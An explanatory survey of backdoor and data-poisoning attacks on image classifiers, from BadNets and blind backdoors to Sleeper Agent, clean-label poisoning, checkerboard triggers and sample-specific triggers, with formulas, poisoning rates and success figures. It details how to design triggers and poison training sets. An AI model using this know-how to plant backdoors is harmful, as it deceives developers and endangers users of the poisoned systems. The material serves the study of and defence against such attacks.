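# Backdoor and data-poisoning attacks that leave the training loss unchanged

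## What it means to attack a model and leave its training loss alone

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data to change what the trained model does. It can produce a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, word or feature, called the trigger. For example, a road-sign classifier with a backdoor might read every sign correctly except stop signs with a certain sticker, which it would report as speed limit signs.

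Many of these attacks need no access to the victim's training code. The victim runs its own software with its usual training objective on a dataset it has collected or downloaded, and poisoned examples in that dataset create the backdoor. Other attacks tamper with the objective or the finished model. Telling these kinds of attack apart requires some understanding of what training computes.

### Training on clean and poisoned examples

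An image classifier is a function $f_\theta$ with a large number of adjustable parameters, written together as $\theta$. It learns from pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an image and $y$ its label. For each pair, a loss $L(f_\theta(x), y)$ measures how badly the model's output fits the label. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is close to zero when the model gives the labelled class a probability near one and grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. Diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise from a picture step by step, use the error in the predicted noise instead. Either way, training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over the $N$ examples as small as possible:

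$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Training software takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of their loss (how the loss changes as each parameter changes), moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with the next batch. None of these steps checks where an example came from or whether its label is correct.

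Suppose now that an attacker supplied some of the examples. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, split the resulting problem into two sums:

$$\theta_\alpha = \arg\min_\theta \left( \sum_{(x,y)\in D_b} L(f_\theta(x), y) \;+ \sum_{(\tilde x,\tilde y)\in D_p} L(f_\theta(\tilde x), \tilde y) \right)$$

Here $D_b$ holds the clean examples and $D_p$ the poisoned ones. The function $L$ is the same in both sums. The split exists only on paper, since the victim has a single list of examples and runs through it in the ordinary way. The share of the list that the attacker controls is the poisoning rate:

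$$\alpha = \frac{|D_p|}{|D_p| + |D_b|}$$

Dividing the two sums by the total number of examples turns the objective into $(1-\alpha)$ times the average clean loss plus $\alpha$ times the average poisoned loss. The poisoned data therefore affect the parameters just as a second objective with weight $\alpha$ would, although nobody has added one to the code.

Even a weight of one per cent can have a substantial effect, because lowering one sum need not raise the other. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* that triggered inputs look different from clean ones, and that a sufficiently flexible model can fit both. In their analysis, how well a fixed trigger works depends on the poisoning rate, the size and direction of the change that the trigger makes to an input, and the distribution of the clean data.

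"Unchanged loss" therefore means that the attacker doesn't alter the function $L$ or the way the victim's code applies it. The loss values will still differ somewhat because the examples differ, and training will produce different parameters, which is the purpose of the attack.

Most papers report two measurements, and *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) gives the standard definitions. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen output, the target class. An attacker wants both to be high, since a visible drop in clean accuracy would warn the victim. Papers do not always measure ASR the same way. Guo and colleagues count triggered images from every class except the target class, while some papers study attacks on a single source class and report success on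 that class alone.

### Degrading a model, shifting one answer, planting a trigger

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. The oldest kind is availability poisoning, which lowers a model's overall performance rather than planting a backdoor. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes such an attack on the spam filter SpamBayes. The attacker sends spam filled with words from legitimate email. Once those messages enter the training set as spam, the filter starts to score legitimate mail as spam too. Victims usually notice availability poisoning because ordinary performance figures fall.

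Targeted poisoning is much narrower. Geiping (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, made small changes to correctly labelled training images so that a model trained from scratch on them would misclassify one particular test image. The attack uses no trigger and doesn't alter the test image, but the attacker has to choose that image before training starts.

A backdoor gives the attacker a rule that carries over to new inputs: add the trigger and the target class comes out. The price is a second point of access. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data, because somebody has to get the trigger into the input. (There are exceptions, one of which comes up below.)

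NIST also lists poisoning incidents outside the laboratory. Users poisoned Microsoft's chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its release in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter. Someone also submitted near-identical ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to make it misclassify that ransomware family. All of these systems kept learning from new inputs after release. As NIST describes them, none of the incidents involved a trigger, and the backdoors discussed below are all experimental.

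### Three routes to a backdoor

Wang and colleagues list three ways to attack a model: poisoning only the training data, poisoning the data and also interfering with the training process, and modifying the model directly. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) still lists the same three.

The data-only attacker needs a way to get examples into the training set, which can be as simple as posting images online where the victim's scraper will find them. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes a third party who can change anything in a dataset before releasing it but knows nothing about the victim's architecture or loss function. Guo and colleagues instead assume an attacker who knows the architecture, the loss and the training settings. Both attackers are poison-only, meaning they can only add or alter examples and can't change the loss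 even if they know it. They may or may not control the labels. The poisoning is called dirty-label if it uses false labels and clean-label if every label is correct for its example.

Interfering with training requires more access than poisoning data, because the attacker must run the training, for instance as a contractor, or have gained access to the code. An attacker with this access can change the loss. Wang and colleagues cite one such loss-altering attack from 2021, which adds a term to the training objective to keep the model's internal representations of clean and triggered inputs close together. BadDiffusion, an attack on diffusion models, also changes the objective. But an attacker can also interfere with training without changing the loss. Data-ordering attacks change only the order in which examples arrive, so they are loss-free but not poison-only.

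To edit a model directly, an attacker needs a copy of the trained weights, write access to them, and a way to pass the altered copy to the victim, such as a model-sharing site.

Researchers draw these boundaries in different places. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) uses only two groups, data poisoning and supply-chain attacks, and includes both altered losses and edited weights in the second. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark for language models, classifies modified loss functions as "weight poisoning" and describes its data-poisoning attacker as having full control over the training process. A paper's label for its attack therefore doesn't reliably show whether the victim's loss was left unchanged. Readers can check this in the paper's threat model, which states what the attacker can see and change.

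### Blind backdoors: adding a term to the loss

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) gives the clearest example of an attack that alters the loss. The attacker compromises the part of a codebase that computes the loss. Most training pipelines include a good deal of open-source and commercial code, and the popular repositories the paper examined tested only the shape of the loss, not its value. The attack is called "blind" because the attacker knows the task, the general kind of data and the plausible architectures, but never sees the training data, the training run or the resulting model. The victim's stored dataset stays clean.

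During training, the malicious code computes the ordinary loss $\ell_m$ on the current batch. It then makes triggered versions of the inputs in memory, attaches the attacker's labels, and computes a further loss $\ell_{m^*}$ on those. In the basic attack, what goes back to the rest of the program is a weighted sum:

$$\ell_{\text{blind}} = w_0\,\ell_m + w_1\,\ell_{m^*}$$

The victim keeps their own optimiser, architecture and even criterion, such as cross-entropy, and only the value that drives the parameter updates is different.

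This has the same form as the weighted average for a poisoned dataset, but the weights are set differently. A data-only attacker gets whatever weight the number of poisoned examples provides, while the blind attacker's code can compute its weights during training from the gradients of the two losses, using a method for balancing conflicting objectives. In at least one experiment, balancing the losses this way worked better than any fixed share of poisoned inputs tested. The model in that experiment read two-digit handwritten numbers, adding the digits when it saw one trigger and multiplying them when it saw another.

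On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, a classifier trained from scratch reached 65.3% clean accuracy both with and without the backdoor, and the backdoored version labelled 99% of triggered images "hen". A model for counting faces kept about 87% accuracy at counting but could also identify four particular people, with 62% accuracy, when a special pixel was off. A backdoored model for judging film reviews rated reviews that mentioned a chosen name as positive 98% of the time. An untouched model already did so 53% of the time, so an attack success rate means little without its baseline. Anyone might mention the name in a review, which makes this attack an exception to NIST's rule that backdoor attackers must control the test input.

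Computing the additional term takes another pass through the model, which changes the computational graph, the record of operations that connects inputs to loss. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose that developers publish a signed graph and that training software compare its own graph with it at every iteration. This defense looks sound against this particular attack, provided that the attacker cannot tamper with the signed graph. It would not stop data poisoning, because uncompromised code produces a graph that matches the signed one even when the training data is poisoned.

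### Editing weights, with no training loss at all

*Data Free Backdoor Attacks* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to plant backdoors in trained classifiers without data or retraining. The method selects one neuron in each layer before the output. It changes the first neuron to respond almost only to the trigger, and changes the others to amplify that response and carry it to the target class. The attack success rate was 100% on every model tested. Clean accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. The larger losses were on ImageNet, where one network dropped from 76.13% to 73.51%. Each edit took less than a second without a GPU. Two years earlier, *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin) reported success rates of at least 96% from changing weights by hand, but that method needed a small number of sample inputs to guide the changes.

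In a loss-free attack, the victim minimises its ordinary training loss, and doing so installs the backdoor. The data-free attack doesn't fit this definition, even though nobody computes a training loss during it. The attacker installs the backdoor by editing the weights after training has ended.

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a test in which a defender received backdoored models, reset their weights and retrained them on a different dataset. Backdoors from BadNets-style poisoning and from handcrafted weights disappeared completely, while one built into the network's architecture survived. Resetting the weights worked against BadNets because the defender also stopped using the poisoned dataset. The backdoor would probably return if a victim reset the weights but retrained on the same poisoned data.

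### When the attacker minimises a loss of their own

Many poison-only attackers do a lot of optimisation. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, wanted a backdoor that would work although every training label was correct and the trigger appeared nowhere in the training set. They wrote the attacker's task as one minimisation inside another:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_s}\, L\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(x+p),\, y_t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta(\delta) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

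The right-hand part is the victim's training, with the ordinary loss and the correct labels $y_i$. The $\delta_i$ are faint changes to a few of the images and are zero for the rest. The left-hand part is the attacker's goal, which is for the trained model to classify images from the source class $D_s$ as the target class $y_t$ when they carry the trigger $p$.

Solving this exactly would require differentiating through an entire training run, which is infeasible for deep networks. The attacker instead approximates the solution using a surrogate model trained to stand in for the victim's. On this surrogate, the attacker adjusts the chosen images until the gradient of the ordinary loss on them points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's objective. *Witches' Brew* had used the same method for single images. Goldblum and colleagues explain that it works because, when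 the two gradients align, the victim's standard training steps also lower the attacker's loss.

On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, altering 50 images gave an ASR of 24.71%, and altering 500 gave 85.27%. Clean accuracy in the larger attack was 92.16%, compared with 92.31% for a clean model. All the altered images belonged to the target class, so the 500 images were 1% of the dataset but a tenth of that class. The surrogate had the same architecture as the victim's model but different starting weights.

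*Sleeper Agent* involves two losses, but only the ordinary training loss runs on the victim's machine. The attacker optimises the other beforehand, and its only trace is faint changes to some training images, so the attack is fully loss-free. In a blind backdoor, by contrast, $\ell_{m^*}$ enters the victim's own updates, and a careful reader of the code could find it there. A poison-only attacker does not have to optimise anything. In BadNets, the 2017 attack from which much of this literature descends, the attacker put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels, and ordinary training then produced the backdoor.

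## Image classifiers poisoned with false labels and with true ones

The attacker in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) can control more than the training data, although later papers usually cite it as a data-poisoning attack. *BadNets* considers users who pay an outside company to train a network, or who download a trained one. The malicious trainer can do anything during training, even set the weights by hand, as long as the finished network has the architecture the user wanted and passes the user's accuracy check. In the experiments, though, the trainer mostly added poisoned images to the training set and trained the network in the ordinary way.

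### A patch in the corner of the image

An attacker who could redesign the network could easily add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the normal output. Since the user had fixed the architecture, Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether training could fit both functions into one standard network.

BadNets first tested the attack on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean image. The attacker added the trigger to copies of randomly chosen training images, gave the copies false labels and retrained the network. BadNets tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 ordered pairs of true and false digits. In these tests, error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and the network failed to output the attacker's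 digit for at most 0.09% of triggered images. A harder version, in which the trigger had to make the network read every digit as the next one up, worked on more than 99% of triggered images. The attack still succeeded when triggered copies made up only 10% of the training data.

In some runs, the training error did not converge until Gu and colleagues changed the step size and batch size. These changes did not alter the loss function, but an attacker who could only poison the training data could not have made them.

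The second test used 8,612 images of American road signs and a detector that classified signs as stop, speed-limit or warning signs. Gu and colleagues pasted one of three stickers, each about the size of a Post-it note, onto images of stop signs and relabelled the images as speed-limit signs.

| Sticker used as trigger | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed-limit signs |
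|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues report that their backdoored detectors had clean accuracy comparable to the baseline, which is roughly true on average. But all three were less accurate on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, and accuracy fell by 12 points for the detector with the bomb sticker trigger. A user who checked accuracy class by class would have had a fair chance of noticing a problem.

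BadNets tested its backdoored detector on a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck to it. The detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This is only one photograph, but it suggests that a physical trigger doesn't have to exactly match the digital one used in training.

Gu and colleagues also retrained the last layers of a backdoored network for American signs on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones. A network built the same way from a clean American one scored 70.2% on triggered images, so part of the backdoor had survived. Poisoning alone did not produce the larger drop of 25% mentioned in the paper's abstract. To get that, they also edited the model directly by multiplying the weights leading into the neurons that responded to the trigger.

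### Triggers blended into faces

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) dropped the assumption that the trainer is malicious. Their attacker resembles an insider on a data-collection team, who can add a few images to the training set but knows neither the model nor the rest of the data. They attacked a face-recognition system that learned to identify 1,283 people from about 600,000 video frames. Without poisoning, its accuracy was 97.83%.

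The smallest attack needed only five images in 600,000. The attacker took a photograph of one person, made five slightly noisy copies and labelled them as somebody else. In all ten repetitions, the system identified the photograph and fresh noisy copies of it as the wrong person every time, while clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%. This backdoor works only on near-duplicates of one photograph, so it resembles targeted poisoning more than a backdoor triggered by a sticker on any road sign.

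Triggers that work on any face required more poisoned images. One such trigger is a faint picture blended into the whole image. With 115 poisoned images, a blended cartoon reached an ASR of 83% and blended random noise reached 97%. Both figures depend on making the pattern stronger at test time than in the training images. When the noise had the same strength in both, the ASR was 54%. Using a fainter pattern in training suits an attacker because people may inspect the training set, while test inputs may go unchecked.

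The other kind of trigger was a pair of glasses. Pasting purple sunglasses onto 57 training faces gave an attack success rate of around 90%. When the glasses were faint in the training images and solid at test time, 57 images with purple sunglasses still gave more than 90%, but 57 with large black-framed glasses gave 7.25%. With 577 poisoned images, every pair tested gave more than 90%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the face.

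The attackers then tried real glasses. Five friends each posed in two pairs, reading glasses and sunglasses, for photographs from five angles. To test each person, the attackers put photographs of the other four into the training set, along with digitally edited faces. The sunglasses worked from every angle for two people with 40 poisoned images, but not for the other three even with 200. The reading glasses worked less well, although with 80 poisoned images they worked for everyone from at least one angle.

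### Why ordinary training learns the trigger

None of these attacks needed a special loss, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose an attacker stamps a patch on 500 of 50,000 training images and relabels all 500 as "bird". Now take a model that has learned the clean task well but makes no use of the patch. Shown a stamped truck, it might give "bird" a probability of 1%. Cross-entropy is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the listed label, so the loss on that image is

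$$-\ln(0.01) \approx 4.6$$

The stamped images are one per cent of the data, so they add 0.046 to the average loss. If the model gives the right label a probability of 99% on every clean image, the 49,500 clean images add about 0.01. More than four-fifths of the remaining loss then comes from the stamped images, and the model can remove nearly all of that share by learning that the patch means "bird".

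For a standard classifier, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the labelled class's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of that class. Its size is 0.99 for a stamped truck and 0.01 for a well-classified clean image. These sizes add up to 495 for the 500 stamped images and 495 for the 49,500 clean ones. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) makes the general point that gradient descent gives the most weight to examples the model gets wrong.

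The 500 stamped images have little in common except the patch, so updates that strengthen the link between patch and label reinforce one another, while updates tied to a particular truck or cat mostly don't. The network therefore tends to learn the patch rule, though it could in principle lower the loss on these images by memorising each one as a separate exception. No clean image contains the patch, so the rule adds almost nothing to the loss on clean data.

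The false labels also train the network to rely on the patch over other cues. Trucks, cats and ships that carry the patch are all labeled "bird", so to fit those labels the network has to let the patch override everything else in the picture. The attacker needs this override at test time, and it is difficult to produce when the labels are true.

### What makes a trigger effective

The calculation above assumes that the model can tell stamped images from clean ones. Wang and colleagues worked out how much this matters, for a two-class problem in which the attacker adds the same fixed trigger to each poisoned input. (Triggers that differ from image to image, which come up in the next section, fall outside their analysis.) If one measures error as the average absolute gap between predicted and correct probabilities, their upper bounds simplify to

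$$R_{\text{clean}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + h}{1-\alpha}, \qquad R_{\text{trigger}} \le \frac{R_{\text{mix}} + h}{\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the poisoning rate and $R_{\text{mix}}$ is the model's ordinary learning error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The overlap term $h$ is the probability that, along the trigger's direction, a clean input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average. The bounds apply when the trigger is long enough compared with the distance between the two classes in that direction.

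More training data will usually shrink $R_{\text{mix}}$, but it does not change $h$, which depends only on the trigger and the clean data. Because of the two denominators, a poisoning rate of one per cent hardly changes the guarantee for clean inputs but makes the guarantee for triggered inputs a hundred times looser. An attacker who can poison only a little of the data therefore wants a tiny $h$, which they can get by using a large trigger or by pointing it in a direction where clean data hardly vary.

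A trigger's direction can greatly affect how large it must be. If the clean data in each class follow a bell curve in every direction, the best trigger of a given size lies along the direction with the least variance, and to work, its squared length has to grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of training examples. If the clean data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any size along it will work. Natural images come close to this, since most possible arrangements of pixels never occur in photographs. This helps explain why triggers too faint for people to see can work.

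When Wang and colleagues brightened a corner patch on CIFAR-10 images, the attack's success rate rose from 87% to 99%, as their analysis predicts. They leave open what happens when the poisoning rate shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

### Spare capacity and the number of poisoned examples

An earlier theory is most useful for that open question. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, Manoj and Blum (2021) asked what kind of model can hold a backdoor. They describe a successful attack as "learning two classifiers in one", where one labels normal inputs correctly and the other, chosen by the attacker, applies to inputs that never occur naturally.

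Their measure of the room for a second classifier is called memorization capacity. Take the set $\mathcal{H}$ of all classifiers that the training procedure could produce, and let $h^*$ be the correct one. The capacity is the largest number $k$ of separate, non-empty sets of inputs $X_1, \ldots, X_k$ with the following property. However one assigns labels $b_1, \ldots, b_k$ to the sets, some classifier $\hat{h}$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

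$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \ \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\big] = 1$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of clean data. In words, the model can give arbitrary answers on $k$ groups of irrelevant inputs and still make no mistakes on real ones. In their framework a backdoor exists if the capacity is above zero and cannot exist if it is zero.

A linear classifier scores an MNIST image by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. If a corner pixel is zero in every clean image, its weight has no effect on any clean prediction, and training can set that weight to whatever value fits the poisoned labels.

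Manoj and Blum also show, for models with unused directions of this kind, that the number of poisoned examples needed is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails, and $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H})$ is a standard measure of how flexible the set of classifiers is. The size of the clean dataset doesn't appear. A victim who collects ten times as much clean data lowers the poisoning rate tenfold, but the same number of poisoned examples still suffices. The attacker may not need to know much about the data either. In a linear model with far more dimensions than the data use, a random direction makes a good trigger with high probability.

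All of this assumes two classes and a learner that fits its training set perfectly. It also isn't much use as a test for deep networks, because they almost certainly have spare capacity. The paper shows that some natural learning problems leave no room for a successful backdoor. Under certain assumptions, a defender can also detect a heavily poisoned training set through adversarial training, which means training a model to stay correct when its inputs are altered in the most damaging way allowed. If a known margin separates the clean classes and the trigger is smaller than that margin, a linear learner required to keep the margin cannot bring its loss to zero on a sufficiently poisoned dataset. The value of the loss then reveals the poisoning, even though its formula hasn't changed.

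If spare capacity is what matters, simple models should be vulnerable too. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) repeated BadNets-style poisoning on logistic regression, a linear support vector machine and a random forest. Each training set had 8,000 images, from either MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, and the poisoning rates were 5%, 10% and 20%.

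The attack success rate was between 96.67% and 100% in every case. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 1.15 percentage points on MNIST and 3.3 on Fashion-MNIST. When Khan and Abusaqer changed labels at random without adding a trigger, accuracy fell by as much as 7 points. The random forest, which builds decision trees and doesn't use gradient descent on cross-entropy, was the most accurate model on clean data, yet the attack success rate against it on MNIST was 100% at all three poisoning rates. These rates are high, though, and the trigger is easy to see. Even the lowest rate meant 400 poisoned images, so the results don't show how few would have been enough.

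### Stamping correctly labelled images

An attacker who uses false labels risks having people notice them. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a CIFAR-10 training set by loss. Of the 50,000 images in the set, 100 carried a patch and a false label. About 20 of these were among the 300 images with the highest loss, and anyone looking at them could see that the labels were wrong.

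Suppose the attacker instead stamps only real birds and leaves their labels alone. A model that already gives a stamped bird a 99% probability of being a bird has a loss of about 0.01 on it. Five hundred such images add 0.0001 to the average loss, about 460 times less than the falsely labelled ones did. Learning the patch would therefore barely reduce the loss, and since the bird's own features agree with the label, nothing in training makes the model favor the patch over them. Turner and colleagues tried this simple version on each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and even with a quarter of the class stamped, the ASR passed 50% for only one class.

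They made the poisoned images harder for the network to classify but still recognisable to people. One method used an image generator to move each picture part of the way towards another class. The other, which worked better, used small adversarial changes to the pixels, which raise the loss of a separately trained model. They then added the trigger and kept the correct label. The picture still looks like a bird, but it is hard for the network to classify from its natural features, so the patch again helps the network predict the label.

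With adversarial changes and a visible patch, poisoning 75 images (0.15% of the dataset, or 1.5% of the target class) gave an attack success rate above 50% for half of the classes. A fainter patch needed at least 300 images when the victim also trained with random flips and crops. As in the face-recognition experiments, showing the patch at full strength at test time helped a lot. The full patch worked almost every time in cases where the faint patch worked more than 20% of the time. Test accuracy stayed at 92% with flips and crops and 87% without. It fell only when the attacker poisoned the entire target class, because the network then relied completely on the patch and could not recognise clean images of that class.

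Turner and colleagues also checked the mechanism by tracking the loss on the poisoned images during training. With the patch, the loss was as low as on clean images, or lower. When they removed the patch, the loss stayed high. The network had evidently learned the patch instead of the birds. Adding a little random noise to the images strengthened the attack, but heavy noise weakened it, probably because a network that sees the patch only on very noisy images never learns to follow it when the rest of the image clearly shows something else.

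Most of these results assume an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training procedure and has data from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who prepared the poison using a different architecture and a different dataset. The attack was somewhat less effective but still worked much better than plain stamping.

### Keeping the trigger out of the training set

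The patch can still attract attention. *Sleeper Agent*, the gradient-matching attack described earlier, keeps it out of the training set. In a comparison that allowed only faint changes to one per cent of the training images, Souri and colleagues measured an average ASR of 80% for their own method and 3.7% for Turner and colleagues' method. They had to make the older attack's changes fainter to fit the limit, so the comparison provides little evidence of how that attack performs with the more visible changes it was designed for.

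Here too, poison that is harder to see is less effective. When Souri and colleagues halved the largest permitted change to a pixel, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 85% to 37%.

The 85% ASR also depends on knowing the victim's architecture. When the poison was prepared on a single surrogate, the ASR against victims with other architectures was only about 30%. Using several surrogates with different architectures, none matching the victim's, raised it to between 54% and 58%. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images altered, the ASR was 44% against one architecture and 41% against another, and clean accuracy fell by two to three points. The altered images all came from the target class and made up roughly half of it.

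These figures are averages over randomly chosen pairs of source and target classes. Souri and colleagues write that the attack succeeded on nearly every triggered image for some pairs and on very few for others. They also warn against assuming that methods developed on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet will work on messier datasets.

### A trigger worked out without training data

Both of these attacks require a surrogate model and a good deal of computation. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, went back to stamping correctly labelled images with a fixed pattern, and put the effort into choosing the pattern. They measure how far a trigger $\delta$ of strength $a$ separates triggered images from clean ones by

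$$\frac{a^2}{2}\,\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of clean images, a table of how their pixels vary together. The value is large when the trigger points in a direction where clean images vary little, which is the same advice that Wang and colleagues' theory gives. The attacker doesn't know $\Sigma$, so Yang and colleagues replace it with a general assumption about photographs: neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. The pattern that departs furthest from this is a fine checkerboard. No training images go into the derivation, although the attacker does need some images of the target class to stamp.

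On CIFAR-10, stamping 20 of 50,000 images gave an attack success rate of 95.72%, and stamping a single image gave 74.41%. With 20 stamped images, the model's clean accuracy was 94.55%, compared with 94.14% for an unpoisoned model. Under the same limits, Turner and colleagues' method and *Sleeper Agent* both had success rates below 1%, though both were designed to use far more than 20 images.

On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Checkerboard reached an attack success rate of 83.76% with 520 poisoned images, and only 59% with 460. The 520 images were 0.4% of the dataset but 40% of the target class, a share that few attackers could expect to control. The success rate also depended on the network's architecture. On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images gave rates between 89% and 99% on convolutional networks, the traditional design for image recognition. The rates were 50% and 36% on two transformers,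 a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

The experiments also show that a trigger has to be both statistically unusual and something the network picks up during training. The theory's formula covers only the first requirement. Yang and colleagues computed the best trigger from the real covariance of CIFAR-10, which should have worked better than one based on general assumptions about photographs, but it achieved only 10%. When they restricted the calculation to patterns of brightness, with no variation in colour, the resulting trigger looked much like a checkerboard and achieved 93%.

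It's also not clear why plain stamping works here when Turner and colleagues found that it mostly fails. The network may learn the checkerboard early, before it can recognise the target class. At that stage a ten-class model gives every label a probability of about 10%, so the loss on any image is around 2.3, and learning a cue shared by several images can reduce the loss even if their labels are true. But when Yang and colleagues tracked losses on CIFAR-10 while testing a defence, the poisoned images had losses similar to or higher than those of clean images, so they did not seem easier to learn. Whatever the explanation, Turner and colleagues' argument about correctly labelled images seems to depend more on the trigger than it first appeared.

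The checkerboard's fine pattern also makes it vulnerable to blurring. Strong blurring cut the attack success rate to almost nothing on CIFAR-10 and to 10–13% on the ImageNet subset. A coarser pattern with more poisoned images brought the rate back above 50% on both datasets.

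## How one poisoning method takes many kinds of trigger

A poison-only attacker decides which training examples to poison, how to alter them and what labels to give them. Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Can Attack*, write the alteration as a function $T$, which adds a trigger to an input, and the labelling as a function $\eta$. If $S$ is the set of examples the attacker chose, Guo and colleagues' two sums become

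$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i \notin S} L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{i \in S} L\big(f_\theta(T(x_i)),\, \eta(y_i)\big)$$

The attacker controls $S$, $T$ and $\eta$, and the victim controls $L$ and $f$. To make the model assign every triggered image to one class, the attacker makes $\eta$ a constant. In the harder BadNets digit test, where the model had to read each digit as the next one up, $\eta$ added one to every label. A clean-label attacker keeps the labels unchanged and takes $S$ only from the target class.

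Since $L$ stays the same whatever $T$ is, researchers can take a published attack, replace one part and keep the rest. The victim's software will still run on the result, but how well the network learns the backdoor depends on the data, the network and how well the parts work together.

### Patches

The simplest $T$ overwrites the same few pixels in every poisoned image, as BadNets does. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained more than 11,000 backdoored classifiers to find out which properties of a trigger matter. They varied the size, position and colour of a square patch, along with the poisoning rate, on four network designs and three datasets. All the poisoned images had false labels. The networks were pretrained, and the victim froze most of their layers while adapting them to the new task.

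Patch size affected the attack success rate more than the poisoning rate did. In one test with 1% of the images poisoned, widening the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the success rate from 40% to more than 90%. With the largest patches, the poisoning rate hardly made a difference. The comparison is reasonably fair because the patch's area and the poisoning rate (0.5% to 2%) both varied by a factor of four.

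Abad and colleagues found no position or colour that worked best everywhere. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small patches did much worse in the middle of the image than in the corners. On TinyImageNet, patches in the middle worked and patches in the corners mostly failed. Black patches also did badly in the corners of MNIST images, where the image is already black and $T$ barely changes it. These results fit Wang and colleagues' theory, in which a trigger's strength depends on how clean images vary at the place and in the direction of the change. They also mean that an attacker who can't test on data similar to the victim's has to guess, in part, which position and colour will work.

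The attack's success also depends on the network. AlexNet, the oldest of the four designs, had an ASR near zero when only its last layer was trainable, but the attack began to work when more layers were. Abad and colleagues conclude that backdoors are easier to plant in networks trained from scratch, although they are unsure why the attack was less effective on AlexNet than on the other networks.

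### Patterns spread over the whole image

A blended trigger, like the cartoon in Chen and colleagues' face-recognition attack, gives the network a weak signal at every pixel, while a person may see a slight haze. But the pattern is the same in every poisoned image, so a defender can search for it.

*Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by making a different pattern for each image. The attacker trains an encoder network to hide a short text in a picture with as little visible change as possible, and trains a decoder with it to read the text back. The text is always the same, but the pixel changes that carry it depend on the picture. The attacker then runs some training images through the encoder, gives them the target label and passes the dataset on.

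The encoder has several loss terms of its own, but its training ends before the victim's begins. Li and colleagues state that their attacker doesn't need to manipulate the victim's training loss or model structure. They contrast this with another attack from about the same time, which also used image-specific triggers but had to control the loss. So the kind of trigger an attack uses doesn't determine whether it alters the loss.

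With 10% of the training images poisoned, the ASR was 99.5% on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and 100% on photographs of 100 celebrities, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Poisoning 2% was enough to raise the ASR above 95% on both datasets. Abad and colleagues got weaker results with the same kind of trigger on their mostly frozen networks, where the ASR was at best 90% with 2% poisoned and 50% with 0.5%. In the setting where this trigger reached 90%, a patch reached 99%.

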